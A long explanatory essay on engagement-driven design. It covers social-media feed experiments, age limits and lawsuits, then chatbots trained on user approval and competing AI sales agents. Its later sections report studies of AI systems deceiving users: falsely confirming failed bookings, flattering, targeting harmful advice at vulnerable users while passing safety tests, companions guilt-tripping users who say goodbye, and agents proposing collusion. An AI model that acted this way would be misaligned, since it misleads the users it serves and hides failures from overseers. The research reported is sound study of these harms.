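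A student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there may not be making a mistake, unlike someone who keeps paying for a forgotten subscription. She knows about the harm and still has a good reason to stay. A company can strengthen that reason by making it more painful to be absent. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't have an iPhone.

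Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this kind of trap can arise without competition, on a single platform, as long as people who stay off it feel left out. Competition wouldn't necessarily free users, because a student who moved to a better network alone would still be missing from the one her friends use.

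## Attempts to change the feeds, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, companies have adjusted their feeds, researchers have tested alternatives, and governments have restricted who may use feeds and for how long. Most of these trials measured how much people used a service, because that is easy to record, but use does not show whether people were better off. Hiding toxic posts, for example, slightly reduced use in one experiment and worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression in another.

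### Survey answers in the ranking formula

YouTube's watch-time ranking counted an hour that a viewer later regretted the same as any other hour. To correct for this, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube uses the responses it gets to train software that predicts how everyone else would rate each video. According to Arab News, the aim is to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing.

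The predicted ratings then enter the score. The Mozilla Foundation points to a 2019 paper in which Google engineers describe balancing engagement against satisfaction. The engineers multiplied the predictions together after giving each a weight, which they set by hand. A simplified version is

score = *E* × *S*^(*b*)

where *E* is the number of minutes a person will probably watch, *S* is the chance of a high rating, and *b* is the weight on satisfaction.

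| Video | Expected viewing | Chance of four or five stars | Score if *b* = 0 | Score if *b* = 0.5 | Score if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity feud | 10 minutes | 30% | 10 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| A guitar lesson | 6 minutes | 80% | 6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

When *b* is 0.5, satisfaction counts but the feud still comes first. So a company can truthfully say it ranks videos for satisfaction even if it gives satisfaction too little weight to change what people see.

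Competition can make it hard for a site to keep a higher weight. Suppose the change reduces a video site's viewing by 3% this month but would raise it by 5% after a year, as satisfied viewers return more often. A site without rivals can wait for the gain, but if viewers spend the spare minutes on a rival's feed and get used to opening it, the gain may never come. The site's managers would also have to explain a falling share of viewing for months before they could show any benefit.

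*The New York Times* reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and had trained a model to demote the bad ones. People then opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a milder version of the change that did not reduce visits. A monopolist would also want to avoid losing visits, so the decision alone doesn't show that competition was the reason.

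Surveys also miss harms that viewers don't recognize. Someone who believes a video about a fake cancer cure may give it five stars. YouTube dealt with such videos separately. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. It reports that the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70% that year.

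YouTube's 70% figure leaves out people who subscribed to the channels or searched for the videos. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* describes later outside research, which found that most users don't see hateful videos but that YouTube can still strengthen the echo chambers of those who do. These findings are consistent with the 70% figure, but the research began after the change, so it can't show how much the change achieved.

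### Fewer notifications

Facebook's data scientists tested sending people only a few notifications. Use fell at first, which would normally have ended the test. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the team let it run for a year because they suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often. Use gradually recovered and ended higher than among people who still got all their notifications. Satisfaction also rose.

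In this test, as in Google's tests of search advertising, a company found that annoying its customers had hurt its own business. Users were lucky that their satisfaction and their use of Facebook eventually rose together. If use had stayed low, Facebook would have had the same evidence that users preferred fewer notifications, but also a financial reason to ignore it.

Instagram reduced its notifications differently, by estimating how much each one would raise a person's chance of opening the app. Its older model sent notifications to people who were likely to click on them, but many of those people would have opened the app anyway. Suppose Ana opens Instagram on 60% of days with a notification and 58% of days without one, while Ben opens it on 20% of days with one and 5% of days without. The older model would notify Ana. The newer one would notify Ben, because a notification raises his chance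 of opening the app by 15 percentage points and hers by only 2. Meta (2022) reports that the newer model let Instagram send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

Ana no longer gets interruptions that had no effect on her. Ben gets interruptions because they prompt him to open the app, though he may be trying to stay away from it. The new model can't predict whether he will be glad he opened it.

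### Tools for users

Social networks have also given people ways to limit their own use. Meta's *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) lists nearly ten such tools introduced since 2018, including a page showing how long people spend on Facebook and a Quiet Mode that mutes most notifications. YouTube lets viewers reject a video or a whole channel, but the Mozilla Foundation found that these controls did not effectively block unwanted recommendations.

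A company can offer a tool for limiting use without wanting it to work very well. A TikTok prompt that encouraged teenagers to stop after an hour reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in October 2024. TikTok judged the tool's success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust in the company. In early 2022, Instagram raised the lowest daily time limit that people could set from 10 minutes to 30, TechCrunch reported at the time.

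Stricter limits reduce use more. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones. Some could set daily limits for each app, with changes taking effect only the next day. Without being paid to set limits, they spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on social media, YouTube and web browsers over 12 weeks. Someone with perfect self-control wouldn't need such a limit, so the drop suggests that people had been using these apps more than they wanted to.

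Another group received $2.50 for each hour they cut, and reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. If people respond in proportion to the payment, the limits worked about as well as charging $1 for each hour on these apps, which would have reduced use by about 22 minutes a day. The paid group kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which is evidence of habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model that accounts for habit and for people's failure to foresee their own lapses. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied, or about 48 minutes a day. This figure comes closer than any other in the literature to measuring the use people would reject on clear reflection. It is an estimate of unwanted time, not lost happiness, and it depends on the model as well as the experiment.

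A social network loses advertising income whenever such a limit works. Apple and Google, which make the operating systems for most phones, are better placed to offer limits, much as browser makers were better placed than websites to block pop-ups. But Google also owns YouTube, so it too can lose advertising income when limits work.

### Changing the order of posts

Critics of engagement ranking often propose a return to chronological feeds. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested this with Meta's cooperation and published the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, some of the more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users who consented to the study saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

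People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, with a drop of about a fifth on Facebook. Instagram users shifted some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. The chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but on both services it showed them more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which the usual ranking had been pushing down. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political polarization, knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured.

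The change would therefore have been expensive for Meta, and some of the lost time would have gone to rivals. The main measured benefits for users were a more civil Facebook feed and less time spent on Meta's apps, if they wanted that. The study is a limited test of ranking because participants' friends still used ranked feeds, and three months may be too short to change long-held opinions. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Facebook had used emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so for part of that time the comparison group did not see an ordinary feed.

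A more selective change did affect attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues describe a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and a browser extension moved them down the feed for some people and up for others. Moving the posts down made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel about two points cooler. People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X.

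The extension's two-point effect is about as large as the change in Americans' feelings over three years, according to Piccardi and colleagues, but nobody knows how long it lasts. The extension changed only one kind of post, while the chronological feed replaced several at once, and some of those changes may have cancelled out. The two experiments also took place on different platforms and during different elections, so their results don't contradict each other.

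### Age limits in China and Australia

In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of play for *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). They found that an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it. The records did not include players' ages, so heavier play by adults could have masked a fall among minors. Minors could also have borrowed adults' accounts to get around the limit. China tightened the limit to about three hours a week in 2021, after the study period.

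Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from holding accounts. A journal editorial, *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), lists ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and puts the maximum fine at AU$50 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

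The official evaluation surveyed families just before the rule and about three months after it. The main sample was 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. The figures below come from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026).

| Survey result | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
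| Child says most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child says those without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parent is unaware of the child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Of the children who said why they still had an account, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and another 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Social Media Today reports that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million under-16 accounts, but a child can have several accounts and open new ones. A separate study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds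 and did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

Companies that compete for teenagers are likely to check ages weakly, because a platform that checks strictly loses young users to one that doesn't, unless the regulator makes both comply. Some children did move to other services. The eSafety Commissioner found that children used messaging services and online games more often, and that more of them used Pinterest, BeReal and Reddit (which the rule covers).

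The second, third and fourth rows of the table may matter more than the first. Bursztyn and colleagues found that many students stayed on TikTok for fear of missing out. A rule that makes it more normal to be off the app could therefore help even children who would otherwise have joined. But the eSafety Commissioner found little or no change in most children's well-being, offline activities or problematic use, and 65% of children thought the rule had not affected them.

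That is weak evidence against the rule, since most children with accounts had kept them. Even a larger fall in use might not improve mental health much. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and mental health. The official surveys also have no comparison group, and children's habits may differ between December and April for other reasons. The evaluation's twelve-month survey is scheduled for November and December 2026.

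### Addictive design before regulators and juries

The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act to challenge the design of feeds. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching and liking videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok agreed that August to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main app breached the Act because of its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It suggested removing endless scrolling and adding effective screen-time breaks, among other changes. TikTok rejected the finding. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend similar duties to other services.

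American plaintiffs have relied on older law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over the design of the companies' products and the companies' own statements about them. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) also reports that, a day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from predators.

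The Los Angeles damages were only $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, but Rossini (2026) points out in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that thousands of similar claims are pending. If 2,000 of them ended the same way, the companies would owe $12 billion. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The jury decided whether these designs harmed one person, so the verdict is weak evidence of their average effect.

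A larger trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and lasted eight days. Twenty-nine states had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by teenagers. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed with 47 states to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal. Rossini puts the cost at roughly 1% of Meta's expected revenue and notes that the settlement keeps part of the evidence about Meta's own research out of public view.

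Facebook and Instagram will limit teenagers in those states to a combined two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits. Private messages are exempt. Unlike most of the earlier tools, these limits apply by default. Endless scrolling and personalized ranking remain, though teenagers can choose a feed without personalization.

#### Paying to bind competitors

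Under the agreement described in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company will pay about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's own limit will drop to one hour and its block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

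Meta's reason is that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Ichihashi and Kim's model implies the same when people have a fixed amount of time to spend, and the Instagram users in the 2020 experiment did move some of their time elsewhere. But Meta could want limits on TikTok and YouTube even if few teenagers switched, because the limits would weaken its competitors. The clause shows that Meta cares about its rivals' restrictions, but not how many users it would lose by acting alone.

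TikTok settled with Alabama a month later on weaker terms. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, reports that Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. Alabama therefore has a financial interest in other states settling. Keller knows of no precedent for Meta's offer to pay officials for imposing rules on its competitors. She also warns that such settlements let states obtain restrictions they might not be able to enact under the First Amendment, and that users have little chance to object.

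Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in Oakland, doubts that shorter sessions are enough. He compares the limit to two hours a day of alcohol or cigarettes (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). He wants Meta to change what it recommends, and expects some teenagers to be distressed when the app shuts while they still want more. An auditor will review Meta's compliance for the first five years. The new protections will arrive over four to six months (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta*), so the earliest evidence on whether teenagers sleep more, feel better or just open another app will come in 2027.

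## Chatbots trained on user approval, 2019 to 2026

A feed rewarded for clicks can raise its score by finding posts that a user already likes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that it can also do so by changing the user so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable than moderates, so a feed that learned this would push people towards the extremes, although nobody had designed it to. Russell believed this was already happening and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

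Whether a system learns to change its users' preferences depends partly on how far ahead it counts its rewards. Suppose a user clicks on 12% of neutral articles and 10% of partisan ones, but after seeing 20 partisan articles she starts clicking on 15% of them. A short-horizon learner, which counts only the next click, keeps showing her neutral articles and gets 12 clicks per 100 articles. A long-horizon learner, which counts clicks over all 100 articles, shows her partisan ones and gets 14 (2 from the first 20 articles and 12 from the other 80).

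### Can a feed learn to change its users?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a simple game to show that training a program to ignore future rewards can be difficult. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its reward in the next round by a whole point. A program that maximises only its current reward should always defect, and programs with ordinary short-horizon training did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, many programs cooperated, though each still learned only from its current reward, because the replacement step had favoured programs whose behaviour raised their later rewards.

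A company does something similar when it tests several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the best. Each version may be trained only to predict the next click, but the month-long test also favours versions that change their users so that they click more. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news feed in which seeing an article always increased a simulated reader's interest in its topic. Readers' interests changed faster and further when the researchers added a step that replaced weaker programs with better ones. They also rotated the programs among different groups of readers, so that no program could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news feed.

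In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-horizon and long-horizon feeds using simulated users whose tastes gradually adapted to what a feed offered. They measured how much users valued the items they chose, both by their tastes at the time and by their original tastes. One version of the long-horizon feed was penalized for shifting users' tastes away from where they had started, or from where they would have gone under a random feed.

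| Feed | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The ordinary long-horizon feed produced the most engagement by getting people to like things they would originally have considered worthless. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company with rivals might be reluctant to accept.

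The evidence that real feeds have learned to change users in order to get more clicks is weak. Carroll and colleagues deliberately simulated users who would engage more if the feed changed them, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. YouTube and Meta had used long-horizon learning in some of their systems, so they had the means. But ranking formulas like Twitter's mostly predict a user's next few actions. Changing someone's politics would also bring a smaller and slower gain than showing them what they already like, so a learning system might never detect it. The experiments on Twitter and Facebook show that feeds can select hostile posts and affect how readers feel, but not that a feed learned to change its readers to get more clicks.

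### How users' reactions become rewards

A feed selects from posts that other people have written, while a chatbot writes each reply for one person, who may have just told it her worries. The chatbot therefore has more ways to please her and more information about which might work.

Companies train chatbots in several stages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on examples of good answers, then has the model write its own. OpenAI scores these answers with several reward signals, which can cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Users can supply one of these signals by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

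A company can also infer approval from what people do. Chai Research runs an app on which chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a scoring model on records from 50 million partial conversations to predict whether a user would write back after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer.

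A thirty-day test compared scoring models trained to predict different things. One predicted whether users would accept a reply or ask the app to replace it.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

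Of the three methods, choosing replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but brought back the fewest users. Conversation length was thus a poor proxy even for Chai's commercial aim, much as clicks had been for YouTube. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who stayed were enjoying themselves and did not measure whether the app was good for them.

### Training on simulated approval

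Chai chose among a chatbot's drafts but left the chatbot unchanged. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot directly on approval, using language models to play the users and give the ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that behaved well in most of their tests before this training. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket and could not see that the booking software had failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, because they gave it higher ratings for doing so.

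Most people probably would not reward such advice. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from how they described themselves and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two with these users on average, but would have a 13% chance of including none. The chatbot scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

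Two remedies achieved less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false reports about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

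The experiment used simulated users, and real people may be harder to fool or may complain. The researchers reply that only a small minority of real users would have to behave like the simulated ones. They found similar harms in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All these models are now old and small, but later experiments also made models more deceptive by training them to win sales and votes from simulated audiences.

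### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

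A small increase in the weight on user approval can change which answer training favours. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the other signals and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher total once approval counts for more than half as much as the other signals.

The version OpenAI chose was known inside the company as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that HH stood out in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. But members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

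OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, 25 April. The company later wrote that relying on the positive signals from users was "the wrong call". Its account and the newspaper's differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

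Many users noticed right away. One asked as a joke whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over such problems even when A/B tests looked good.

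The reversal was partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. An older version would have been safer in this respect, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Subtler flattery therefore stayed in the product for months after users had objected to the ridiculously obvious kind.

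#### Who was harmed, and what competition did

The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Such cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis or how many would have happened without it. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, including some whose problems had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

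OpenAI and MIT researchers had earlier followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people use it more. Safety researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not act on the idea for months, partly because some employees considered the study too small and poorly designed.

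In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. A team that included psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

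Turley's message is unusually direct evidence that competition puts companies that show restraint at a disadvantage, though a company could also win daily users by making its product more useful. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people's return visits show they find ChatGPT useful, but return visits had also favoured HH.

### Flattery and trust

OpenAI's users are not unusual in liking agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants then discussed personal conflicts, including some from their own lives, with either a sycophantic or a more balanced chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing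 to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. One reason may be that the sycophantic chatbot rarely mentioned the other person's point of view.

The harm in such a case falls partly on someone outside the conversation, who can't rate the chatbot's response. The user may also never trace a lasting quarrel to advice that she liked. She is in a similar position to patent-medicine buyers who recovered from a cold and credited the syrup, except that a chatbot's owner can automatically collect her approval and train the chatbot on it.

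People also approve of chatbots that mislead them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, but those who heard the case for the theory found the model more informative and came away with more trust in AI. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories, and GPT-5.2 refused nearly every request to promote one. Companies can therefore prevent some of this harm with little effort, but they can't rely on user ratings to do it.

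### Companions that resist goodbyes

Companion apps sell a relationship, so a user who leaves can lower the measure their owners use to judge success. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play a user, chat briefly with companions on six popular apps, and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app. Roughly two in five replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as suggesting that the companion would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, or carrying on as if there had been no goodbye. One app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies, so the technology doesn't make these tactics inevitable.

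In experiments, these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase. Some tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A one-hour test would therefore favour a guilt trip that might lose customers over a year, just as short tests of search advertising favoured showing too many advertisements.

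Longer relationships can involve stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom shared parts of their chat histories. When one man complained about studying, his companion said it was worried he would leave when his life improved. A woman who planned to delete her app began to doubt the decision after the farewell conversation. Another companion threatened suicide when its user tried to end the relationship.

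Chen and Hiniker call designs that exploit people's urge to look after a relationship "relationship-based deceptive patterns", and argue that companies profit from them. Interviews can't show whether a company chose these behaviours, trained them by accident or left users to create them. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. Several participants used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companions also did some good. One participant who paid $40 thought the help with his mental health was worth it. Another participant's companion encouraged her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it.

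Automated tests cover more systems. *DarkBench* (2025) scores chatbots on 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, including trying to build a false friendship, favouring the developer's own products, and changing the meaning of a text when summarizing it. Across the 14 models tested, about half the replies contained the targeted pattern. The share is probably much lower in ordinary use, where prompts are not written to provoke these patterns. The researchers also acknowledge that their definitions may reflect their own biases.

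In 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation by chatbots in experiments with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. They found that how often the models used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot's score on a test like *DarkBench*, which counts manipulative replies, may therefore be a poor guide to its influence on users.

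### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether chatbots can change people's political opinions without being noticed. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

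Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect was very small, although hidden influence is often considered the most dangerous kind. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, which people may rarely do, while the open one could argue for a whole conversation.

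The large effect of the open conversation fits earlier research. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information quickly, since coached human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. Supplying information is not in itself manipulation, though Costello and colleagues showed that the information needn't be true to persuade people.

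Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this ability has not translated into persuasion outside experiments. One reason, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggest, is that a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. This is reassuring about a company or government trying to change people's views on a policy, but less so about sycophancy, which pushes people further in a direction they already favour, on subjects they raise themselves. The experiment also covered only one policy and did not test whether a chatbot can influence what people buy or how long they stay.

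### Advertising and companion laws

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a reason to keep people talking and to influence what they buy. Each additional question from a subscriber on a fixed fee adds to the company's costs, while one from a free user who sees advertisements may also bring in more revenue. But OpenAI was already setting targets for daily use when it depended on subscriptions, so charging a fee doesn't remove the incentive to keep people talking.

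In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, and the test began in February. OpenAI said the advertisements would be labelled and separate from the answers, that advertisers would not influence the answers, and that it did not optimize ChatGPT for time spent.

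Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements, and ran Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots interrupted personal advice with sales pitches. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out advertisements of that kind. The commercials warned customers about a rival's product, which should be rare under the theory of hidden fees. The warning may also win fewer customers than it should, because someone who understands it can keep using the free chatbot and ignore the advertisements.

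Anyone can check whether an advertisement is labelled, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company has started to reward longer conversations in training, or whether its chatbot's answers have shifted slightly towards its advertisers' products.

Lawmakers have concentrated on companion apps. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Companies must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever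 is greater.

An early draft of SB 243 addressed the cause more directly. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The law still lets companies choose each reply to keep users talking, and a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every evening may never see the three-hour reminder.

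## AI agents that compete for customers and profit, 2025 to 2026

Companies have begun to let AI agents write product listings, talk to customers and bargain over prices. Users rate a chatbot by whether they liked its answer, but the owner of a selling agent usually cares about sales or profit.

Competition rewards deception by AI agents only if deceptive agents win more often than honest ones, and an agent can make false claims often without gaining from them. For deception to spread through competition, someone must also train new agents on the winning messages or copy the agents that wrote them. Most experiments cover only part of this process, and in several of them language models play both the customers and the sellers.

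### A simulated year of vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by Andon Labs, puts AI agents in charge of rival vending-machine businesses at the same location, usually four at a time. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has a simulated year to make as much profit as it can. The agents buy stock, set prices, and can send one another money, goods and private e-mails. Their instructions tell them to run the business profitably and don't mention honesty or deception.

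*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 e-mails that agents built on 13 models sent one another over 20 simulated years. It classified an e-mail as misaligned if the message contained a false factual claim, a threat, an attempt at manipulation, or a proposal to collude, for example by fixing prices.

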